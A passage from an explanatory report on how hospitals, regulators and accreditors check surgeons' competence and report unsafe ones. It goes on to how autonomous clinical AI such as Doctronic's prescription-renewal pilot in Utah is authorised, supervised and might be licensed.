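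Even a hospital that wanted to catch Perwaiz would have had trouble doing so through routine performance review. A surgeon who operates on healthy women may well have a low complication rate, and his high volume would have counted in his favour. A reviewer could have found the problem only by asking whether each patient needed the operation, and his false records would have misled anyone who relied on the chart alone. Comparing his notes with laboratory reports, or the dates on consent forms with the dates of appointments, would have been a better test. A hospital employee eventually went to the FBI.

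### Jayant Patel in Oregon and Queensland

Jayant Patel's case shows how a surgeon restricted in one country can practise without those restrictions in another. His employer in Portland, Oregon, restricted his surgery in 1998 after reviewing his cases. In 2000 the state's medical board barred him from operating on the liver and pancreas and required second opinions for other complicated surgery. He gave up his New York licence in 2001. In 2003 he began work at Bundaberg Base Hospital, a public hospital in Queensland, Australia, and soon became its director of surgery.

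The Queensland Public Hospitals Commission of Inquiry (2005) found that Patel had concealed his disciplinary history when he applied to register. The certificate he supplied from Oregon referred to an attached order, but the attachment was missing, and the Queensland board registered him without asking for it. The hospital was supposed to have a committee of doctors examine his credentials and define which operations he could do, but it never did. Instead, the director of medical services gave him interim privileges, which continued without that review.

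That second check might have mattered even if the committee had never learned about Oregon. Patel operated to remove patients' oesophaguses at a hospital whose intensive care unit could support a ventilated patient for only a day or two. A committee could have refused permission for the operation for that reason alone, whatever its view of the surgeon. Toni Hoffman, the nurse in charge of intensive care, objected within weeks of Patel's arrival and complained repeatedly over the next two years. Managers valued Patel partly because he did enough planned surgery to meet the hospital's funding targets.

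Hoffman finally went to a member of the state parliament in March 2005. Soon afterwards a journalist searched for Patel's name online and found the American restrictions. The inquiry concluded that poor care by Patel had contributed, or might have contributed, to 13 deaths. But Australia's High Court overturned his manslaughter convictions in 2012, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud over his registration.

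### A surgeon under investigation in Ireland

Foreign doctors' records are easier to search for now, but someone still has to interpret an unfinished investigation. In 2026, Sinai Hospital in Baltimore hired Connor Green, a children's orthopaedic surgeon who was under investigation in Ireland and had agreed to stop practising there, according to *Sinai Hospital hires pediatric surgeon under investigation in Ireland* (Cohn, 2026).

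Green had worked at Temple Street children's hospital in Dublin. He took voluntary leave in 2023, and he was referred to the Irish Medical Council, the national regulator (The Irish Times, *Spinal surgeries report by Hiqa*, 2025). In September 2023 the Irish health service ordered an outside review of one Temple Street consultant's care, following what Medical Independent (2023) described as very serious concerns about poor results in spinal surgery. The health service expected the review to take a year, but it was still unfinished three years later (Griffin, *CHI spinal surgery review still incomplete three years after concerns were raised*, 2026). Green resigned in 2026 after three years on leave (The Irish Times, *Spinal surgeon who said he would not practise medicine in Ireland*, 2026).

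A separate inquiry by HIQA, Ireland's health watchdog, examined how the hospital came to implant metal springs without the European safety mark in children's spines between 2020 and 2022. *Independent review of governance at Children’s Health Ireland* (2025) found that Temple Street had no formal process for several disciplines to assess and approve new implants together. When anyone did seek approval, a clinical director made the decision. HIQA also thought that long-standing problems within the orthopaedic team had kept people from asking important questions.

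None of this establishes that Green is an unsafe surgeon or that Sinai failed to check his record. A hospital may hire a doctor who is under investigation, and it can limit the doctor's privileges and supervise their work closely. But the usual American checks are weak in a case like this. The NPDB collects reports from American organisations, so a query probably would not return an Irish hospital's concerns. An American medical regulator was told of the inquiry, according to The Irish Times' *US medical regulator was informed of inquiry into Irish paediatric orthopaedic surgeon* (2026). When an inquiry goes three years without a conclusion, a competent surgeon cannot clear his name, and a hospital considering an incompetent one has no finding to rely on.

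Similar gaps exist between European countries. The Irish Times (2025) found that 11 doctors sanctioned by British authorities, some of whom had been struck off, remained on the Irish register with no public notice of the sanctions. Another 16 doctors sanctioned in Ireland were able to keep working abroad. The Irish Medical Council said that proper procedures had been followed in every case. If so, the procedures allow these gaps. The European Union plans to share doctors' professional histories between countries (The Irish Times, *EU plan to share doctors’ professional history in crackdown on struck-off medics*, 2026).

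### The 2026 audit of veterans' hospitals

Famous cases cannot show how often the ordinary process fails. *Veterans Health Care* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines routine practice more closely. GAO looked at five of the more than 170 medical facilities that the Veterans Health Administration runs. It identified 104 practitioners whose care had raised concerns between January 2020 and July 2024, and compared each facility's response with the administration's policy requirements. GAO chose the five facilities for their variety, not at random, so the results cannot be generalised to other veterans' hospitals or to private ones.

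| Step | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summary suspension | Finish within 30 days | 8 of 36 did, 25 took longer, 3 unclear |
| Review of past cases after a suspension | Finish within 30 days | 2 of 23 did |
| Start of a report to a state board, after an exit review finds poor care | Within 7 days | 3 of 23 did |
| Whole process of reporting to a state board | Finish within 100 days | 5 of 28 did, 18 took 104 to 763 days, 5 unclear |

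The administration's policy suggests the 30-day and 100-day limits but does not require them. An overlong suspension keeps a possibly dangerous doctor away from patients, but it is unfair to a competent one and lengthens waiting lists. A late report to a state board leaves other hospitals uninformed, so a doctor whose report took 763 days could have been working elsewhere for two years.

More worryingly, one facility suspended all of a practitioner's privileges over concerns about patient welfare but let the practitioner keep treating patients. Another used an administrative suspension, which is meant for matters such as long illness, for a doctor whose clinical care was in question. The doctor resigned during the investigation, and because the facility had recorded the wrong kind of suspension, it never considered whether to report the resignation.

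The facilities never began the process of deciding whether to report a total of seven practitioners with documented concerns. Two of the seven had lost their jobs over their clinical care, and their exit forms recorded that reporting to the state board should start immediately. GAO claims only that nobody had decided, not that all seven should have been reported to the NPDB or a board. The Department of Veterans Affairs agreed to review the seven again and expected to finish by December 2026.

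The facilities did better at planning focused evaluations (FPPE), generally setting out the period and the expected improvement in advance, as policy requires. But their record-keeping was poor. They could find no documents for seven of 33 reviews of past cases. None of the five could give GAO a complete and accurate list of the practitioners it had reviewed or reported, and GAO found 16 more practitioners by reading committee minutes. Mistakes could also harm practitioners. One facility may have reported a doctor to the NPDB for retiring under investigation without first holding the limited hearing that policy requires.

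Revenue probably does not explain most of this, because veterans' hospitals do not depend on surgeons to bring in paying patients. A hospital can fail to act on a dangerous doctor even when nobody wants to protect him. Staff blamed turnover, poor training, scattered files and wrong advice from regional offices. They also struggled to find reviewers. A review of past cases normally needs three outside practitioners, usually from the same specialty, and their hours reviewing do not count towards their own productivity targets.

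### Hospitals that have never reported anyone

Outside the veterans' system, the clearest sign of trouble is how few reports hospitals send to the NPDB. Before it opened in September 1990, the federal government expected about 5,000 hospital reports a year, and the American Medical Association expected 10,000. The average through the end of 2007 was 650 a year, according to *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, which Levine and Wolfe wrote for the consumer group Public Citizen.

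| By the end of | Hospitals that had never reported a privilege action |
|---|---|
| 1993 | About 75% |
| 2007 | 49% (2,845 of 5,823) |
| 2023 | About 45% |

Because the measure is cumulative, a hospital that reports once leaves the group for good. The share should therefore fall over time even if nobody's behaviour changes, so the decline does not mean that hospitals have become more willing to report. Even so, the share fell surprisingly little in the 16 years after 2007. The list of hospitals also changes as some close and others open, so the three figures are only roughly comparable.

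Some hospitals have never reported because they are small and rarely have anything to report. At 650 reports a year from about 5,800 hospitals, the average hospital would file one every nine years. A small rural hospital may have a dozen doctors, do little risky surgery and send its difficult cases elsewhere. At a quarter of the average rate, it would file one report every 36 years and, if its reports came at random, would have a 62% chance of filing none between 1990 and 2007. Consistent with this, about 75% of hospitals in largely rural South Dakota had never reported by 2007, compared with 25% in Connecticut.

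Hospitals may also solve problems before they become reportable. A surgeon may never need a restriction if she accepts extra training or if, before anyone investigates, she agrees with her chief to stop doing an operation she does badly. The early forecasts could also have been wrong. The American Medical Association's figure came from a study that counted 2.5 disciplinary actions per hospital per year, and many of those may have been too minor or too brief to report.

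Hospital size cannot explain everything, however. Up to the end of 1993, Nevada had 8.5 reports per 1,000 hospital beds and South Dakota had 0.7, according to a federal inspector general's study that Levine and Wolfe summarise. Even among large states, California's rate of 3.7 was well above New York's 2.1. Doctors' competence is unlikely to differ that much between states. The small size of some hospitals also does not explain the low national total, since it only affects how the reports are spread among hospitals.

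There is also direct evidence that hospitals avoid reporting. In a 1994 study of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest, 20% said that since the NPDB opened they had made more use of measures that avoid a report. They monitored doctors more (13%), required further education instead of restricting privileges (12%), had doctors resign or surrender privileges (7%) or kept penalties under 31 days (5%). The first two may be good responses to a mild problem, but keeping a suspension under 31 days is harder to justify on clinical grounds.

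A comparison of state laws is more telling. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, University of Washington researchers found that hospitals in states with strong penalties for failing to report were 40% more likely to have reported someone to the NPDB over five years than those in states with none. That came to about 11 extra reports per 100 typical city hospitals. Fining hospitals for not reporting doesn't make their surgeons worse, so the most likely explanation is that hospitals in states without penalties were leaving out cases they could have reported. States that impose fines may also differ in other ways, such as having stricter regulators. A 1999 study found that most states had no penalty, and by November 2008 no hospital had ever lost its federal immunity for failing to report.

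### What a hospital gains by staying quiet

A hospital that revokes a surgeon's privileges bears the burden itself, while much of the benefit goes to patients the surgeon would otherwise have treated elsewhere. Letting the surgeon resign quietly protects the hospital's own patients with far less burden. These incentives are enough to explain what happened at Baylor, even if nobody there wished to harm patients in Dallas.

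The most obvious cost of removing a doctor is lost revenue. At Redding Medical Center in California, two heart doctors performed unnecessary procedures on more than 600 patients between 1995 and 2002, according to a study that Levine and Wolfe quote. Under the hospital's bylaws, one of them should have been suspended on every day of 1992 for refusing to complete his records. The hospital never suspended him, because the money he brought in gave him influence, which he used to block peer review. The eventual cost was far higher, as the hospital's owners paid about $54 million to settle the federal case and set up a $395 million fund for 769 patients. But those payments came years later, and only because a whistleblower brought in the FBI.

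Hospitals also fear being sued by the practitioners they discipline. A hospital with immunity under the 1986 Act can still spend years defending a lawsuit, as the Poliner case showed. Patients can sue the hospital too, but in some states they are unlikely to win. Texas courts require a patient to prove that a hospital acted with malice in granting privileges, which weakened the claims of Duntsch's patients. A Texas hospital could therefore reasonably have feared a lawsuit from Duntsch more than lawsuits from his patients.

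A hospital that lets a doctor go may also say very little about him afterwards. In *Kadlec Medical Center v. Lakeview Anesthesia Associates* (2008), an anaesthetist in Louisiana lost his job because his partners believed he was taking drugs at work, but two of them wrote him favourable references. The hospital where he had worked replied to a detailed questionnaire with little more than the dates he had been on its staff. The anaesthetist moved to Washington State, where a patient in his care suffered severe brain damage during a routine operation. A federal appeals court held that the partners could be liable for misleading the new employer, but that the hospital had no duty to disclose what it knew. After that ruling, a lawyer would probably advise a hospital to give only the dates.

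Reviewers have their own reasons to avoid criticizing a colleague. In a survey published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 96% of doctors agreed that they should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, but 45% of those who had met such a colleague had not done so. A reviewer may depend on the surgeon under review for referrals, and a reviewer who competes with the surgeon may be accused of sham peer review even when the criticism is sound.

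Even a hospital that is willing to act against a doctor can take a long time to do so. An independent study of 245 Californian health organisations, published in 2008, found that they typically tried counselling, education, mentoring and observation before notifying a doctor of proposed final action. The process almost never took less than a year. Each step is reasonable, but together they can leave a surgeon operating for a year after the first complaint, unless somebody judges the danger serious enough for a summary suspension.

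### State medical boards

A state board, unlike a hospital, can stop a doctor from practising anywhere in the state, but it depends heavily on hospitals for good information. An official at New York State's disciplinary office said that 31% of reports from hospitals and similar institutions led to misconduct charges or the surrender of a licence, whereas in many states fewer than 10% of consumer complaints lead to discipline. Hospitals usually gather solid evidence before they report a doctor, because they expect the doctor to sue.

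Boards often take no action even then. Levine and Wolfe found 952 doctors in the NPDB's files who had at least two adverse hospital reports by September 2008 and no later action by a state board. One had nine reports. Some of these doctors may have retired, and boards may still have been investigating the most recent cases. A hospital can also have good reason to stop a doctor performing one procedure when the doctor is otherwise safe to practise. These explanations are less convincing the more reports a doctor has.

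Georgia shows what can happen when a medical board lacks money. Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton (2026), in *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors*, ranked the state next to last nationally for serious disciplinary action. State auditors had warned six years earlier that the board lacked the staff and money to do its job, but the governor and legislature largely ignored calls for a significant funding increase. A low rate of discipline could in principle mean that a state has unusually good doctors, so individual cases are better evidence of weak oversight.

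One of their cases concerns a dermatologist who operated in Georgia on a 13-year-old boy with enlarged breast tissue, a condition that usually goes away by itself. The surgery left the boy disfigured. North Carolina's board, where the doctor also held a licence, ruled that he should never have performed it on a patient of that age. He then made his North Carolina licence inactive. Georgia, where he mainly practises, imposed no public discipline, and his public profile there mentions neither the North Carolina order nor an earlier reprimand from Tennessee.

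A hospital in Georgia that relied only on the state's licence check would therefore miss a lot of information. It should still find other states' actions through the NPDB, which is one reason to require hospitals to query it. Patients cannot search the NPDB for a doctor's record, because federal law does not give the public access to reports on named doctors.

### Accreditation

Accreditors are supposed to notice when a hospital's peer review has stopped working, and at Redding they did. In 1999, state inspectors found that the hospital did not regularly review its heart surgery and had reappointed a surgeon without considering a serious incident. The Joint Commission and an arm of the California Medical Association found the same weaknesses in peer review. The Joint Commission told the hospital to correct them but immediately accredited it for three more years, and the unnecessary operations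 continued until the FBI arrived in 2002.

Whether accredited hospitals are safer overall is a separate question. *JCAHO accreditation and quality of care for acute myocardial infarction* (Chen et al., 2003) compared how American hospitals treated older patients with heart attacks in the mid-1990s. Accredited hospitals tended to give better care and had lower death rates than hospitals the Joint Commission did not survey, but quality varied widely among the accredited ones.

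A larger and more recent study, *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018), found less of a difference. It used the records of 4.2 million Medicare patients at 4,400 hospitals. Of these, 3,337 were accredited and state agencies inspected the other 1,063.

| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Death, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
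| Death, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmission, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmission, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions met the study's preset threshold for statistical significance. Patients did no better at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission than at those with other accreditors. The study gives patients, particularly those having surgery, little reason to feel safer because a private accreditor inspected their hospital. It does not show that inspection is useless, since all the hospitals were inspected in some way.

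Neither study could provide much evidence about unsafe individuals. Suppose a hospital does 5,000 operations a year and 2.4% of the patients die, or 120 people. If one surgeon who does 50 of those operations has twice the normal death rate, the total rises to about 121 deaths and the hospital's rate still rounds to 2.4%. A comparison of average death rates would therefore look much the same whether accreditation was very good or very bad at making hospitals remove such surgeons. A better study would follow hospitals that surveyors had cited for weak peer review, and check whether they later restricted more surgeons and whether those surgeons' patients had been coming to harm.

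## How are clinical AI systems being authorised to act without a doctor?

Surgeons need a state licence and a hospital's permission to operate. There is no settled equivalent of either for autonomous clinical AI, which is software that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises some of this software as a medical device, and Utah is testing other systems under temporary agreements. Two groups of researchers want to license clinical AI much as states license clinicians.

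### Clearing software as a device

The FDA generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The maker states an intended use, which covers what the software does and for which patients, and submits evidence for that use. Makers get most devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, while the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. Federal law exempts some software that only advises clinicians, if they can check the basis of its advice themselves. Software that replaces the clinician's decision cannot use that exemption.

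In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It examines retinal photographs of adults with diabetes and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild diabetic eye disease and about 90% of those without it.

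The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR covers a specific use, like a single line on a surgeon's privilege form. The maker can market it for detecting diabetic eye disease, but not for finding tumours in the same photographs. Unlike a privilege, the authorisation applies nationwide, and the FDA does not check whether a particular clinic takes good enough photographs.

A general-purpose language model fits this system badly because it can do so many tasks, such as taking a history, suggesting a diagnosis, interpreting a blood test and recommending a drug. If a regulator wanted evidence for just 50 tasks in 20 groups of patients, the maker would have to test 1,000 combinations. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, points out that one company may build the underlying model, another may adapt it and others may supply plug-ins, leaving it unclear which of them is accountable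 to regulators.

### What Utah allows Doctronic to do

Utah began with one company, Doctronic, and one task, renewing prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of its Department of Commerce, can set aside state rules for a limited period if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors, asked to use its AI for the renewals. The terms are in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

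The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the names match and searches Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in her health. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves the renewal. Otherwise, it refers her to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist who receives the renewal can also refer it to a doctor.

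Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI and a clinician agreed on the main diagnosis in 81% of cases and on treatment in 99.2%. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. A credentials committee would also distinguish diagnosing a new illness from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood pressure drug.

The list of about 190 drugs works like a delineation of privileges. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Yet the list included levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally adjust using blood tests. The office later proposed requiring blood tests for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and for three drugs that prevent blood clots.

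Those proposals would make some permissions conditional. Before each renewal of the clot-preventing drugs, the AI would ask the patient about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and drugs such as aspirin, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The patient would also have to see a doctor at about 90 days, with further reviews twice a year. The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches.

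### From full review to sampling

Doctronic's agreement has three phases. In phase one, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and doctors then review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients. In phase three, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. They also analyse, every quarter, the cases that the AI referred to a doctor and, every year, the whole system's performance.

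Phase one was originally due to end after 250 patients in total, so Doctronic could have advanced after renewing mostly blood pressure pills, with almost no evidence about antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase two.

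The change moves Utah closer to hospital practice, in which each privilege has its own status, but each group still combines different drugs. The clot-prevention group, for example, includes both aspirin and apixaban, a much stronger anticoagulant, so aspirin could in principle account for most of the 250 renewals.

Even so, 250 cases are far more than a proctor sees. If the AI made no serious error in 250 typical renewals, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 1.2%, compared with 63% for a surgeon after three operations without a serious error. But a surgeon may do a few hundred operations a year, while software could handle 100,000 renewals. At an error rate of 1.2%, that would mean 1,200 serious errors.

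The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but its review plan sets no pass mark. Utah's later agreements with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, and Nolla Health, whose AI treats acne, set numerical targets. The figures for Legion come from the Utah Office of AI Policy.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
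| Task | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Diagnose mild to moderate acne and start treatment |
| Review before the prescription goes out | 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two doctors, for hundreds of cases |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the review plan | Over 98% | At least 95%, and no missed safety stops |
| Next stage, with review afterwards | All renewals for 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly reviews |
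| Long-term review | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

Doctronic's second phase may be less thorough than its agreement requires. The agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases. The state's published account of the later changes includes no reduction to a sample.

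### The first results

In May 2026, Doctronic published results for the first five months. Its AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. Taken at face value, the figures mean that in about 30 of every 1,000 renewals the AI recommended, neither doctor thought renewal was appropriate based on the information it had gathered. In phase two, those 30 would go to the pharmacy before a doctor saw them. If the two companies measure agreement in the same way, the first doctor's 91% would also be well below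 Legion's 98% target.

Doctors considered 31% of the AI's referrals to them overly cautious, which is nearly 9% of all renewal requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more. That would save patients time, but the earlier approval figures would no longer describe the system in use.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical board, reports a more favourable finding, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is reassuring only if doctors' judgements are good. Hospital peer reviewers often disagree about the quality of the same care, so a system could match their rate of agreement and still make mistakes that no competent doctor would. The state also examined how much harm each disagreement could have caused and generally found the risk mild.

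About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses in how the system handled users who deliberately tried to mislead it. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. It has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

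### Who is liable

The agreement waives only the state's enforcement of certain professional rules. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, and patients keep their usual right to sue. Companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money for claims.

Under that waiver, Utah's licensing division also agreed not to take action against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Yet the Utah Office of AI Policy describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched". By phase three, the named doctor may never have seen the case, so a patient may know from the prescription whom to sue, but not whether anyone exercised judgement.

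Doctronic's terms of service originally stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. Utah now prohibits participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

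### The medical board's objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They objected that the AI would authorise renewals without necessary clinical oversight, and that the state had told them about the agreement only after the system went live.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They also noted that the board's role is advisory. This answers the objection to phase one, but the board was also worried about what would happen when that review ended.

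A hospital's governing body may overrule its medical staff, but it has to hear their recommendation first. Utah had consulted individual clinicians it chose itself, which gave it expertise but not the profession's collective view. The board has since formed a working group that examines new proposals with the office.

Critics also objected that the AI could renew drugs without the patient's full medical record. A pharmacy record would show that a patient had collected her tablets, but not that her kidneys had begun to fail. The office acknowledged that such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It decided against making the record compulsory because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and that it note the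 reason if they decline both. The office argued that pharmacists, telehealth doctors and busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little more information. The comparison is fair, although a pharmacist can see the patient and may know her.

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The agency could later reverse that position.

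Seven months into its pilot, Doctronic was still in phase one. Its first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and it needed a new decision by the state to continue. Utah has also approved AI for riskier tasks. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI may write a patient's first acne prescription. It may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

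Utah had about 40 more proposals to assess when it presented to the medical board. It now expects companies to publish quarterly how often reviewers disagree with the AI and with one another, under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. As one long-term option, the state is considering a licence for AI systems like a doctor's, with FDA evaluation followed by a "digital residency" under state supervision.

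### Licensing AI like a clinician

Two articles in American medical journals propose testing clinical AI software, supervising it with real patients and then licensing it for a limited range of work. *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, by Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, appeared in JAMA Internal Medicine in November 2025. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, appeared in JAMA in April 2026.

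| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | An "AI national board examination" for defined skills | At least the median recent human score on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, plus any relevant specialty examinations |
| Supervised period | A pilot in nationally accredited health systems | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing the cases |
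| Scope | Named functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy | Defined tasks in a particular setting |
| Continuing checks | Updated tests every year, plus clinical performance data | Monitoring, and renewal of the licence every one or two years |
| Who runs it | Ideally a federal digital licensing board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards | A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department |
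| Hospital's part | Grants and revokes local privileges within the licensed scope | Validates the software on its own patients, monitors it and reports harm |

Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. After passing its examinations and a supervised period at the clinic, an AI might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. It would handle some routine cases itself and hand over anything serious or outside its scope.

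The examinations are probably the weakest part of the plan. Leading AI models already do very well on medical examination questions, so requiring a median human score would exclude few of them. A good score is useful evidence about a human candidate partly because she has also spent years caring for patients under supervision, but software can pass without that experience. CMS tells hospitals that a certificate alone cannot justify a surgeon's privileges, and the same caution seems even more necessary for AI.

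The supervised period would provide better evidence, but only about the places where it happened. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good performance, but when University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own hospital's patients in 2021, it missed about two-thirds of those with sepsis. Software with a federal licence would therefore still need a local check, as Bressman's group states. A hospital's AI committee would decide which of the licensed functions the software could perform there, just as a credentials committee decides which procedures a state-licensed surgeon may perform.

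Bergman argues for letting AI act alone because there are too few doctors. Software that assists doctors lets each one treat more patients, but the number of doctors still limits the total, and higher workloads may worsen burnout. Only software that handles some care by itself can raise capacity beyond that limit. The argument is strongest where patients would otherwise get no care, and the same error rate would be harder to justify in a city with plenty of doctors.

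Requiring a doctor to approve every decision may also protect patients less than it seems to. Bressman warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation too readily. A doctor who approves hundreds of correct renewals a day may stop reading them closely and catch few errors. Still, Doctronic's first reviewers questioned 9% of the AI's recommendations, so they were evidently not approving everything automatically. Regulators could test for automation bias by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the doctors catch.

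The two groups also disagree about the role of the states. Bergman wants Congress to make federal certification binding on the states and to fund the new office with developer fees. States would still control matters such as supervision and enforcement. Bressman's group gives state medical boards a larger role, with a federal body to coordinate their standards. It would also tie liability to how independently the software works. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for higher-risk work done under supervision, and the developer for lower-risk work that the software does largely alone, which would avoid relying on a named doctor who never saw the case.

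### The bills

In January 2025, David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, introduced the Healthy Technology Act of 2025. It would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the technology. Utah's agreement with Doctronic could meet only the state requirement.

The bill would remove a legal obstacle without creating an examination, a supervised period or a new regulator. The FDA would assess prescribing systems under its device rules, which suit general-purpose models poorly, and each state would decide everything else. A company could then face strict supervision in one state and almost none in another.

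Two organisations are promoting model bills for state legislatures: the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose members include conservative state legislators and businesses. A state law could give a company more certainty than a 12-month agreement that the state can cancel at any time, but a mistake in the law would be harder to correct.

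States were considering more than 250 bills that affect AI when Penn LDI interviewed Bressman and Bergman in 2026. Bergman would discourage states from certifying clinical competence. Bressman accepts state experiments but wants states to set clear standards rather than let developers set the terms. Doctronic's agreement illustrates the concern because the company wrote the safety plan, outside clinicians suggested changes, and the state then adopted the plan as part of the contract.

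### What hospitals are asked to do

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They recommended that hospitals set up a formal governance structure for AI, protect patients' data and tell patients about AI where appropriate. They also recommended that hospitals assess each tool for risk and bias, monitor its performance, train their staff and report safety problems.

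Parts of this resemble privileging. A governance group with clinical and technical members performs some of the functions of a credentials committee and keeps the hospital's leaders informed. Testing a tool on local patients serves the same purpose as FPPE, because a developer's results, like a surgeon's case log, come from elsewhere. Continued monitoring corresponds to OPPE, and the guidance advises more of it for tools that directly affect care.

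But the guidance is voluntary. A hospital that ignores it does not risk a citation from the Joint Commission's surveyors, as it would if it let a surgeon operate without evaluating her new privileges. The guidance covers AI tools of every kind, including those that only draft notes, and does not list the tasks that a particular system may perform alone, so a hospital could follow all of it and still have no clear record of which decisions a system may make without a doctor.

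Reporting differs too. The guidance encourages hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially and without identifying details, for example through patient safety organisations, which collect such reports so that hospitals can learn from one another. Hospitals may report more willingly on those terms, but a hospital considering a product cannot look up its record as it would a surgeon's in the NPDB. Bressman and colleagues propose a public database of disciplined models, which would provide some of this information.

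This local checking does not cover patients who use Doctronic at home, because no hospital grants the system privileges or reviews its results. Utah's AI office therefore has to do the work of both a licensing board and a credentials committee.

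## Could software agents be granted privileges task by task?

A software agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other systems, such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy or issuing a refund. To grant an agent privileges the way hospitals grant them to surgeons, a hospital or company would have to identify the applicant, define what it may do, check the evidence and supervise its first cases. Some of this is easier with software, which can repeat old cases or work through thousands of new ones without affecting a patient. Identifying the applicant is harder, because an agent can change overnight while its name stays the same.

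### Who or what holds the privilege?

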